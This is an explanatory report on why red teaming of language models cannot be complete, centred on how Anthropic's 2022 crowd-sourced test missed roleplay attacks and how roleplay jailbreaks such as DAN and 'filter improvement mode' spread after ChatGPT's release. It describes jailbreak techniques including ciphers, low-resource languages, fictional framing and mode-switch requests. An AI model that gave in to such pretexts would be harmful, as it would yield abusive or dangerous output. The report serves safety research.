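# Why red teaming of language models is never complete, and how roleplay attacks were missed

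## What red teaming is and what a complete test would mean

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, by hand or by machine, to find harmful behaviour so that developers can measure or fix it. In the 1960s the US military used the term for exercises in which a "red team" stood for the Soviet Union and a "blue team" for the United States, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Computer security specialists later adopted it for modelling an adversary. Red teaming can easily show that a language model fails. Whether it can show that no failures remain depends on what a complete test means, which in turn depends on how models come to refuse requests.

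A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to produce a base model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the protection of plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. A chat model is a base model that has had this kind of further training, which teaches it to answer a user.

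An important part of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train the base model on good answers to questions, until it answers them instead of just continuing the text. They then show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train a separate preference model to predict those choices. The preference model can give any answer a score. The chat model then produces many answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

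The same procedure teaches refusal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected two sets of conversations. In one, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which gave the developers examples to train against. A preference model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful answer to a bank robber is also a harmful one. A preference model trained on both learned to favour helpful answers and "the polite refusal of harmful requests". Nobody in this process writes a full list of what to refuse. The model generalises from the conversations that crowdworkers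 happened to have, and nobody knows how it will treat a request unlike any of them until someone tries one.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters are meant to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several kinds, such as putting the request into Morse code, translating it into a language with little training data, filling the prompt with invented examples of a model complying, or splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions. Many leading models now resist most of these, but attackers keep finding others. Developers train models on known jailbreaks, but they need specific examples of a failure to train against it, so an attack that no tester has thought of may still work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers a related problem, prompt injection, in which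 an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. By developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time.

### Who does the testing

Feffer and colleagues compared six published red-teaming exercises and found three kinds of tester. Crowdworkers are people hired for short tasks through online marketplaces, and volunteers at public events play much the same role. There are many of them, but in these exercises they had only 30 to 50 minutes per task. They tended to stay with harms that were easy to produce, and harder ones could go untested. Specialists know a subject such as medicine, law or national security. Companies gave them more time, and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards, but whoever picks the specialists also largely decides which harms get attention.

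Automated attackers are language models that write attacks by the thousand, usually with a classifier (a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless) to judge the replies. They are cheap to run, but the classifier's training data limits what they can find. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues in which human testers were far better than the automated methods of the time at attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Automated methods for such attacks have appeared since.

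Much testing uses benchmarks rather than an inventive attacker. A benchmark is a fixed list of harmful requests or attacks that testers run against a model to measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced harmful output. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Jailbreak-Zero* that no fixed list can cover every risk, and that training a model on the listed items may teach it to memorise them. They propose replacing the list with written policies, each describing a class of harm, and letting the attacker look for any violation. The set they use, from Meta's Llama Guard, has 14 classes. This makes the search much broader, though someone still has to think of the classes.

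### The harm sought and the technique used

Every attack combines a harm with a technique. The harm might be instructions for a weapon, or abuse aimed at a religious group. The technique is how the attacker tries to get it, such as a plain request, a cipher or a translation. In this report, an attack category is a group of attacks that share a technique. A tester who makes plain requests for all 14 Llama Guard harms has tried only one technique. Similarly, trying twenty techniques covers only one harm if the tester always asks for a bomb.

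The attack surface is everything through which someone could get a model to cause harm, so it includes the whole grid. Fourteen harms and twenty techniques make 280 cells. Attackers can also combine techniques, and twenty techniques form 190 pairs, so pairs alone add 2,660 cells. Existing tests leave many of these combinations untested. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), an analysis of prompt injection benchmarks, found that together the benchmarks broadly cover individual attack properties, but many pairs of the less common properties never occur in the same attack.

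The grid also differs for each product. Purpura and colleagues note that the attack surface depends on the type of system, its infrastructure, the conversation history and what the system can access. A model that can read a company's email is open to attacks that wouldn't work on the same model in a plain chat window.

### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage is the share of the attack surface that testers have tried. They use the word for at least three different quantities, and a test can score high on one and very low on another.

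Coverage of prompts is the share of all possible inputs that a test has tried. For any real model it is practically zero.

Coverage of categories is the share of techniques, or of classes of harm, that a test has tried. Ten thousand prompts can all rely on one technique. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on an automated attacker for prompt injection, notes about its own measure that an attacker that breaks many scenarios with a single technique gets a high success rate but low coverage. Coverage also depends on what is counted. By the count in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), about 80% of the known attacks in its taxonomy fall in areas that some benchmark touches, yet no benchmark tests for service disruption.

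Some published coverage figures are based only on successful attacks, so they are hard to read as a record of what testers tried. *AutoPI* counts a technique only once it has worked. Hu and colleagues count a combination of policy and language as covered when the attacker finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts in 10,000 tries. They acknowledge that a low score may therefore mean either a weak attacker or a safe model.

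Coverage of real use is the share of future prompts, from both users and attackers, that resemble something in the test. Hu and colleagues approximate one side of this with a measure they call fidelity. They train a small language model on real users' prompts and check how well it predicts the generated attacks, compared with the real prompts. They found that, with a fixed amount of computing, improving one measure tends to worsen another, because an attacker seeking successes falls back on a few strong tricks or on wording that no ordinary user would produce. Real use matters most to a company about to release a model, and it is the hardest of the three to cover because nobody can sample future users' prompts. Malicious users are even harder to represent because they look for attacks the test left out, and once one of them finds such an attack, others can copy it.

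### Why nobody can try every prompt

Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and consider only prompts of exactly 20 tokens, roughly 15 English words. Any of the 50,000 tokens can stand in each position, so the number of possible prompts is

50,000²⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. A machine that tried a billion prompts a second would need some 3 × 10⁷⁷ years. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish does not help enough. If only 100 tokens could sensibly come next at each position, 10⁴⁰ prompts would remain, and the same machine would need about 3 × 10²³ years. Real prompts can run to thousands of tokens. Chat models also choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that draws a refusal once may succeed the next time; Hu and colleagues sampled five replies to each prompt when selecting attacks.

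This arithmetic does not settle whether a complete test is possible. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Testers divide them into classes that the program handles in the same way and try a few from each. Red teamers could do the same with attack categories, and an automated attacker could easily test a few thousand cells.

Testing a few prompts from each category of attack would be a complete test only if the categories covered every attack anyone might later send. The model would also have to respond the same way throughout each category, so that a few prompts could represent the rest. Techniques that fail separately would have to fail in combination too, and the judge, human or machine, would have to recognise every kind of harm. In ordinary software, a tester can often confirm from the code that, for example, all positive numbers are handled the same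 way. A chat model has no such code to read, and it may refuse only requests like those in its training examples. Purpura and colleagues cite GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which complied with harmful requests in languages with little training data because its safety training had not included such attacks.

The completeness of the list is the most doubtful condition. Testers can draw up a taxonomy and work through it, which omits whatever its writers did not think of, or collect attacks and sort them afterwards, which omits whatever the contributors did not try. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the report on Anthropic's crowd-sourced test, suggests combining the two, but it also calls the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". If this is right, nobody can finish a list of harms. The list of techniques could still be finite,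 because a modest number of techniques might serve for any harm. Statistical methods can estimate how much a test has missed, but only for attacks from the same source as those already tried.

### From Tay to automated attackers

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, and users attacked it in a way the company had not prepared for. Microsoft had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. Fortune (2016) reported that pranksters had provoked it, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), published two days after the launch, Microsoft said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", which it did not explain. It added that it could not fully predict misuse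 without learning from mistakes, which implies that part of the testing takes place in public.

Four years later, researchers at Facebook paid people to provoke chatbots before release. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to hold natural 14-turn conversations with chatbots while goading them into unsafe replies, and to label each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other workers then checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are labeled offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. Xu and colleagues used the data to train a classifier that detects offensive messages in context. Since the labels concern offensive language, the dataset is weak evidence about other harms, such as dangerous instructions.

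Writing attacks by hand is slow and expensive. In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues used a language model to write them instead, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. At DeepMind, they used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), both to write questions and, with a different prompt, to answer them as a chatbot. A smaller model judged whether each answer was offensive.

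The first round gave Gopher no example attacks, only a one-line heading for a list of questions to ask someone, and Gopher filled in the list. Of the 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The later methods built on these results. One put five earlier questions into the prompt, favouring those that had worked, and had Gopher write more like them. Another trained Gopher on the successful questions. A third started from that trained version and used reinforcement learning to reward questions that drew offensive replies. At its most aggressive setting, this last method succeeded over 40% of the time, about eleven times the first round's rate, but its questions were much less varied, with 78% containing the word "invisible", as in what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

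The judge depended on known examples too, because Perez and colleagues trained it on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. In one experiment with whole conversations, they also gave the attacker sample dialogues from that dataset to imitate. The method still went beyond these examples. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 do not appear in the human-collected data. With other detectors, the same approach also turned up private phone numbers and passages copied from the training text.

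In their main experiment, Perez and colleagues kept only text containing a question mark and cut off everything after the first one, which excluded attacks that gave the chatbot an order instead of asking it something. They wrote that a run with no failures would be evidence of low risk on the kind of cases tested, and that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation. Borrowing Microsoft's phrase, they warned against treating their method as a way to find every possible "critical oversight". They also expected that outside attackers might discover a class of harm that a company's own testers had not foreseen.

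## The 2022 crowd-sourced test and the attacks it missed

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its language models. In August 2022 it released a dataset of 38,961 attacks, almost seven times the number of conversations in the earlier Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Ganguli and colleagues, who ran the test, thought their attacks were also more varied, though they did not measure this. They also reported that no worker had asked a model to write harmful code, and that Anthropic's own staff had found a category of attack, roleplay, that was not in the data. In a roleplay attack, the user asks the model to speak as a character, or in a mode, that would not refuse.

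### How the test worked

Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Ganguli and colleagues gave them a short list of example topics but otherwise left the instructions open and did not define harm. They asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per conversation and write down their plan before starting. Because the material could be upsetting, they also told workers to choose only topics they could tolerate. This protected the workers but probably reduced the range of harms tested, since nobody had to try the worst subjects.

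As in the conversations that Bai and colleagues collected, workers saw two replies at each turn and picked the more harmful one. This gave them two chances per turn to catch a bad answer. The instructions asked for four turns, and most conversations had between one and four. Workers then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five conversations, usually on different topics, and workers could do more than one task.

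Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could finish at least two tasks an hour, an average of six minutes or less per conversation. The other 17 came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and earned $20 an hour.

The assistant ran on one of twelve models, four types in three sizes each (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The plain model was a base model with one sample conversation in its prompt, so that it would answer like an assistant. The prompted model had 14 sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, or had been briefly trained to behave as if it did. For the rejection sampling model, a prompted model wrote 16 answers, a preference model scored them, and the worker saw only the two least harmful. The RLHF model was trained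 by reinforcement learning with the same preference model.

Anthropic assigned workers to models at random without telling them which one they had, but it did not spread the attacks evenly. The counts below come from Ganguli and colleagues, with totals and shares added.

| Model type | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 52 billion | Total | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 | 5,152 | 13% |
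| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 | 21,957 | 56% |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 | 3,981 | 10% |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 | 7,871 | 20% |
| All | 7,138 | 8,316 | 23,507 | 38,961 | 100% |

The largest prompted model received 17,739 attacks, or 46% of the total. Anthropic needed these to train the preference model that both the rejection sampling and RLHF models depended on. Much of the exercise therefore served to gather training data, and a smaller part tested the resulting models.

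The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by the preference model's scores, while the other types showed no trend. This result needs some caution because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on this kind of score. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, though Ganguli and colleagues thought this was because these models tended to dodge the question. The prompted models were no safer than the plain ones. Workers' ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size.

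### How varied the attacks were

The test was narrower than its 38,961 attacks suggest. Roughly 50 people, about 15% of the workers, wrote about 80% of the attacks, an average of some 600 each. If each of them had a few favourite approaches, the number of different techniques in the data depended mostly on those 50 people. Ganguli and colleagues also found that some workers were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies. Their main results held when they adjusted their comparison of the models for this, but the adjustment could not reveal techniques that nobody had used.

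Some workers saved effort with templates. One template asked for an insult that began with a given letter and targeted some group of people, and the worker could keep changing the letter and the group indefinitely. Ganguli and colleagues connect this with pay, since workers on Mechanical Turk earn more by finishing tasks faster. The researchers warn users of the dataset that many of these attacks are redundant.

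Raters often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues drew 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, and had three reviewers rate each one on the same scale from 0 to 4. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

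A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Among the three reviewers and the worker who made the attack, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

Suppose that every rater calls 35% of attacks successful, about the rate that workers reported for themselves. Two raters judging at random would agree on 0.35² + 0.65², or about 55%, of attacks. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they agree on about 77% of attacks and disagree on nearly one in four. If a measure of coverage counts only successful attacks, a different set of raters could change which categories count as covered.

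The reviewers also labelled the harm the attacker sought in each attack, using up to two of 20 topic tags. Anthropic had based the tags on published taxonomies of harm, companies' moderation guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations in the data. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common. Reviewers often used the tag "Other", and Ganguli and colleagues concluded that no fixed set of tags was likely to be comprehensive.

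The tags cover less than 3% of the data, but Ganguli and colleagues also mapped the whole dataset. They turned each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its content, reduced each list to two coordinates so that similar conversations sit close together, and labelled the clusters by hand. They included the map again in a short memo from September 2022 and suggested that developers could use such findings to decide where to concentrate their monitoring.

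Nearly all the labels on the map name harms, such as theft, animal abuse, identity theft and racist language. The clearest exception is a cluster of offensive terms starting with a given letter, which is the template described above. A roleplay attack meant to produce racist language would probably appear near the other racist language. The map would therefore not show a developer that roleplay attacks were missing, and the memo does not mention their absence.

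### The gaps Anthropic reported

Anthropic's staff also attacked the models informally, outside the paid test, and found successful types of attack that were not in the released data. Ganguli and colleagues briefly describe one example, roleplay. When staff asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, it complied. When they asked it to enter "4chan mode", after the message board, it produced the kind of abuse that people post there. Ganguli and colleagues say that the attack exploits the model's helpfulness, and later research on roleplay has developed this idea.

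The roleplay finding also limits the study's main result, which was that RLHF models got harder to attack as they grew. This held only for the attacks the crowd tried. The training that had made the model safer did not help against a short roleplay request.

Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python code, and the ability to write code could serve many harms. Yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attack that used this ability, such as a request for a program to knock a website offline. They thought that experts might have tried such attacks, and that they themselves could have told workers these were possible.

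A later study by Google researchers supports them. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared a random sample of the Anthropic data with other red-teaming datasets and with real conversations that users of a proprietary model had flagged for undesired behaviour. They grouped all the data into 20 clusters by theme. Two of these clusters held 44% of the flagged conversations but less than 1% of the Anthropic sample. The cluster for software and image analysis contained 426 of the 3,165 flagged conversations and one of the 3,767 Anthropic ones, while the cluster for ordinary advice and recommendations contained 954 flagged conversations and 20 Anthropic ones.

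The comparison is loose. The users were talking to a different company's model, an undesired answer is not always harmful, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that differences in writing style may have affected the clusters. Even so, as far as one can judge from those users' complaints, the crowd's attacks covered real use poorly.

Workers did try attacks that needed expert knowledge, but they may have misjudged the results. Some asked for instructions to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that these workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge the replies. A layperson may think a confident but useless recipe is more harmful than a terse, accurate one. Workers' choices trained the preference model, so their mistakes could also have affected the scores. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in outside specialist organisations, as Anthropic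 and others later did, and letting workers flag attacks that need an expert to judge.

The paper also mentions in passing that Anthropic's test neither uncovered nor considered copyright and trademark issues, which specialists had looked at when testing DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator.

### Whether anyone has checked for roleplay

Ganguli and colleagues do not explain how they established that roleplay was absent from almost 39,000 conversations. They tagged a small sample by topic, and their map also mainly shows topics. Nobody appears to have published a search for roleplay in the released data, so the only support for the claim is their own statement.

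Later researchers have used the data for other purposes. Weidinger and colleagues sorted their sample by theme, and *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) used the data to study categories of threat. *MapExplorer* (2024) comes closest to studying technique. To build a dataset for work on generating new text from maps like Anthropic's, it had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise the trick that the attacker used in each conversation. Summaries like these would be a good place to start looking for roleplay.

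A search of the data for roleplay attacks would need a definition of roleplay, because workers did ask for fiction. In the sample that Weidinger and colleagues examined, 613 of the 3,767 Anthropic conversations, or 16%, fell into a cluster of creative writing and sexually explicit material. Asking for a story about a racist is close to asking the model to talk like one, and a few conversations may well have included the second kind of request. Roleplay may therefore be very rare in the data rather than completely absent.

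### Open instructions or a list of harms

Ganguli and colleagues attribute the gaps to the "unknown and unbounded" space of possible harms. This explains the missing code attacks fairly well, but it explains the missing roleplay attacks less well. In "4chan mode" the model produced offensive language, which the instructions had asked workers to elicit. The workers knew to look for this harm but didn't find the roleplay technique that produced it.

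Ganguli and colleagues collected attacks first and sorted them afterwards, an approach they call bottom-up, rather than working top-down from a taxonomy. They chose open instructions to encourage creativity, but admitted that they did not know how to strike the right balance. They thought that people may find things that a taxonomy lacks, and cited the frequent use of "Other" as evidence.

Weidinger and colleagues later tried something close to the top-down method. They gave 225 people instructions that a program assembled from up to five parts: a rule to get the model to break, how adversarial to be, a type of use, a topic of the tester's choice and, for some rules, a demographic group to target. The researchers found that the resulting conversations covered the intended subjects and were no more clustered than those from Anthropic's open-ended test or from a public event at the hacker conference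 DEF CON. The open-ended tests had also produced clusters, in areas their organisers had not particularly targeted. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that open instructions do not give broader coverage.

That conclusion is about themes. The instructions specified which rule to break, whom to target and how adversarial the attack should be, but they did not otherwise name techniques. If Anthropic had worked through a taxonomy of harms in 2022, an entry for cyberattacks might well have produced some attacks involving code. But workers could have followed an entry for hate speech many times without being prompted to try roleplay. Only a list of techniques would have suggested it, and the people writing that list would have had to know about roleplay already.

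Once testers know a technique, they can put it in the instructions. One recent exercise with human testers, for example, suggested playing a devil as a strategy. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They describe coverage as "largely a design decision, not a discovery", and argue that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions never mentioned. The staff's discovery of roleplay is a partial exception, because they found it while attacking the model informally, outside the test Anthropic had designed.

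### Why the crowd may have missed roleplay

Ganguli and colleagues do not say why the workers missed roleplay, so any explanation is an inference from how they ran the test and what happened in other tests.

The test probably missed roleplay attacks partly because of the models it targeted. Roleplay helps only against a model that would otherwise refuse, and 70% of the attacks went to plain or prompted models, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A worker who could get an insult by asking for one had no reason to invent a character. Only 7,871 attacks, or 20%, targeted an RLHF model, and 3,081 of those targeted the largest one. The staff's roleplay attacks were on the RLHF model.

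Workers also did not know which model they were testing. If a model refused, a worker couldn't tell whether it was hard to attack or the question was bad, and the next conversation might be with a model that complied. Staff could presumably choose the RLHF model, keep attacking it and use what they knew about its training. Ganguli and colleagues list what testers should know about a model as one of the field's open questions.

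But the target cannot be the whole explanation. If just one in a thousand of the 7,871 attacks had used roleplay, there would be about eight examples. Including attacks on the rejection sampling models, which also resisted harmful requests, brings the number of attacks on safety-trained models to 11,852. Something must also have kept the workers who faced these models from trying roleplay, or from trying it often enough for anyone to notice.

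The small number of prolific workers makes the absence of roleplay attacks less surprising. If about 50 people wrote most of the attacks, whether roleplay appeared depended mainly on whether any of them thought of it, and someone who hadn't could write 600 attacks without it. These workers may also have had similar blind spots. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey, 82% were white and none was under 25. Ganguli and colleagues collected the attacks anonymously, so they could not check whether workers' backgrounds affected the attacks.

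In related work on training the models, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic generally discouraged repetition. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, which included ordinary requests for help as well as attacks. The researchers reviewed these workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with the ones they selected. They also suspected that experienced workers might drift towards more unusual conversations. So the most active workers were not simply the laziest, though their varied conversations may have covered new topics without using new techniques.

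Pay per task can explain why workers did not look for better attacks, but it can't explain why they did not use roleplay. Most workers earned the same for a failed attack as for a successful one, as long as they finished the set, so they had little reason to spend an hour on a model that kept refusing. But roleplay does not take an hour, and a worker who has found a character that works can save time by reusing it with any topic. The 17 workers on hourly pay apparently did not find it either, though they are too few to tell us much.

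The short length of the conversations is an even weaker explanation for the missed attacks. Some attacks need many turns to build up, but the staff's example needed only a request to enter a mode, so four turns were more than enough.

The open instructions probably encouraged workers to vary the topic more than the method of attack. The example list contained topics, each conversation had to stay on one topic, and a set of five usually covered five topics. A conscientious worker could do all of this by asking five blunt questions. The instructions allowed roleplay but did not suggest changing the method of attack.

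Feffer and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this point. They took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic's from 2022, and rewrote them into 45 versions that named different harms more or less precisely. A language model then acted as the attacker, following each version. The broadest instructions had the highest success rate, at 18.3%, compared with 16.1% for the middle level and 17.3% for the most specific. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model, which suggests that instructions can matter nearly as much as the target. But the attacker was a language model rather than a crowd, and the study measured how often attacks worked, not how many techniques they used.

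Testers who attacked safety-trained models in later studies found roleplay attacks. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), researchers attacked their own model between rounds of safety training and sorted the successful attacks into four types, one of which put the model in a role or an imagined situation. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on 28 interviews with people who attacked language models outside any organised test, found a family of strategies based on fiction. It describes these people as working together and enjoying the search for a model's limits. Anthropic's workers mostly attacked alone, for pay, and without knowing whether the model had any limits.

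These cases fit the idea that people find roleplay attacks when they keep trying to get past a model's refusals. They don't prove it, because roleplay attacks on ChatGPT were already spreading publicly by the time of both studies, and the testers may have heard of them.

The released data would allow a better test, because each record includes the type of model, the full conversation and the worker's description of the plan. If the target model was the main cause, disguises of all kinds should be more common in attacks on the RLHF models than on the prompted ones, especially after a refusal. If they are equally rare in both, the workers and their instructions are the more likely cause. For now, the most plausible explanation is that most workers didn't need a disguise, and that the few dozen people who did most of the work had little reason to look for one when a model refused.

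### What the crowd, the laboratory and the training data each lacked

The hundreds of crowd workers in the organised part of the test missed roleplay attacks, if Ganguli and colleagues are right about the data. Anthropic's own staff found the attacks through informal testing and published the fact, so the laboratory as a whole did not miss them. The organised test had careful records, but there is no public count of how many people tried the attacks informally, how long it took them or how often the attacks worked. Ganguli and colleagues planned later work to document more of the failures they had found.

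If roleplay was missing from the crowd's attacks, it was almost certainly also missing from the data that Anthropic used to train its models to refuse. The order of events made the problem worse, because Ganguli and colleagues trained their preference model on attacks against the largest prompted model, before any RLHF model existed. Bai and colleagues break down the whole training set by comparisons between two replies, with about four comparisons in a typical conversation. They had 42,000 comparisons from attacks on a model equivalent to the prompted one, 2,000 from attacks on rejection sampling models and none from attacks on RLHF models. But for ordinary helpfulness, they collected 22,000 comparisons from RLHF models and used them in further training.

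So even if a worker had discovered the roleplay attack while attacking an RLHF model, it would not have been in this training data. The models learned to refuse by training on attacks against a model that seldom required workers to disguise their requests. Closing the gap would have taken another round, in which people attacked the RLHF model and Anthropic trained on the results.

The gap also stayed in the public dataset. Ganguli and colleagues warned against treating the data as covering all possible attacks, but said they would not update it. Part of the dataset is now a standard benchmark. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page in a Stanford collection of AI evaluations, lists 995 items taken from the conversations, with results for 81 models from a public safety leaderboard. It marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that models now do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish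 them usefully. A model with a perfect score has resisted 995 prompts that American crowdworkers wrote by the middle of 2022, most of them probably for models that were easy to attack.

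## How roleplay attacks spread after ChatGPT's release

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat model trained with RLHF, on 30 November 2022, three months after Anthropic had described roleplay attacks in print. Users got round its refusals within a day, often by asking it to pretend. OpenAI (2022) had warned in its launch post that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and had asked for feedback on problems it did not yet know about. It also ran a contest until the end of December for reports of harmful or untruthful outputs, with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its services (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Feedback Contest Rules*, 2022).

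### The first week

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, collected examples from Twitter in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. Some users asked ChatGPT to play a character, or put a forbidden request inside a story or poem. Others told it that it was in a "filter improvement mode", or asked for examples of how a safe model should not answer. The requests to play a character and the claims about a mode closely resemble the two roleplay attacks that Anthropic's staff had found. One user got ChatGPT to list ways past its own safeguards, starting with pretending to be an evil character in a play.

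Not every pretext worked. ChatGPT refused a user who claimed to need the information to make a novel accurate. The successful examples, which included instructions for hot-wiring a car, show that the model complied but not that its instructions would work.

On 4 December the software developer Simon Willison described jailbreaking as a game in *A new AI game* (2022). He told players to ask ChatGPT for ideas for crimes, wait for it to refuse, and then persuade it to answer. He suggested asking what the villains of a novel might do, or what a good person would do in a world of opposites. Starting with a refusal made the game harder, because the model's replies depend on the earlier conversation. Willison doubted that OpenAI could fix the problem, since jailbreaking was easy for anyone with some imagination.

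A day later, another LessWrong user tried the published methods on one request, how to hot-wire a car. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has a copy of the post, *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022). A short instruction to change mode had worked on 4 December, but on the 5th ChatGPT replied that it had no mode other than its default. A longer instruction describing a "filter improvement mode" still worked. Poems and dialogues sometimes worked, but telling the model to ignore its content filter no longer seemed to work.

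The author concluded that OpenAI had patched some of the methods. This is plausible, and Mowshowitz had also seen signs of new safeguards, but the tests involved only a few attempts. OpenAI's launch post said that ChatGPT could answer differently when a user rephrased or repeated a question, so some methods may have failed by chance.

OpenAI kept updating the model. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) reported that the company was using one chatbot to attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. Staff also added jailbreaks that users had found, but users kept rewriting the roleplay attack. The best-known version told ChatGPT to become DAN, short for "do anything now", a different AI model that did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* reported that users got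 ChatGPT to produce slurs and conspiracy theories this way. In February 2023, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, tested how easily ChatGPT would produce bigoted material. It found that the model had apparently become stricter but that a clever user could still get past its restrictions.

### The argument over what OpenAI had foreseen

Mowshowitz's post included a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thought OpenAI had probably believed it was taking serious precautions, but had nobody on its team as creative at breaking things as the whole internet. The comment started an argument on LessWrong about whether OpenAI had failed to foresee the attacks, or had known about them and released the model anyway.

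Yudkowsky based his case partly on ChatGPT's repeated denials that it could do things it then did when someone asked differently. He inferred that its trainers had believed these denials and had been unpleasantly surprised. He later gave up some of this argument, and OpenAI's account also weakens it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that nobody had explicitly put in the model's stock phrase about being a language model trained by OpenAI, and that it had emerged because the people rating answers liked it. The denials may have emerged in a similar way, in which case they are weak evidence of what the staff believed.

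The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist used Anthropic's 2022 test to make a stronger case that red teaming misses attacks. Anthropic's 324 workers had not broken its best RLHF model nearly as badly as the public broke ChatGPT. Nostalgebraist read some of the released attacks and found even the most successful ones against that model rather dull. Either Anthropic was much better than OpenAI at making models safe, or its workers had missed a great deal. The absence of roleplay attacks suggested the latter. A safety-conscious company had made an honest effort with paid workers and still missed attacks that the public would have found within a day, at no cost, if given access to the model.

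Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF while working at OpenAI, drew the opposite lesson from the same paper. Anthropic's staff had found roleplay attacks through informal testing, and in his experience such attacks were not hard to find. He thought OpenAI probably knew about them too, and noted that the company had admitted in its launch post that the model would sometimes comply with harmful requests. On this view, the difficult part was making a model that resisted the attacks.

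Christiano also argued that releasing the model could be reasonable even if its safeguards did not work, because most of the information was easy to find with a search engine, and OpenAI was probably more worried about bad publicity, or about nudging ordinary users towards harm, than about people who went out of their way to get a bad answer. He agreed that public testing was an easy way to find more attacks and to learn how bad the worst ones were.

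Anthropic's paper settles only part of this dispute. It supports Christiano's point that in-house testing can be enough for this category, and nostalgebraist's that a large organised test can miss it. The paper had been public since August, so OpenAI's staff could have learned of roleplay attacks from it. Some of them probably had, though this is a guess. They could also have known about the category without knowing how many variants would work, or how reliably.

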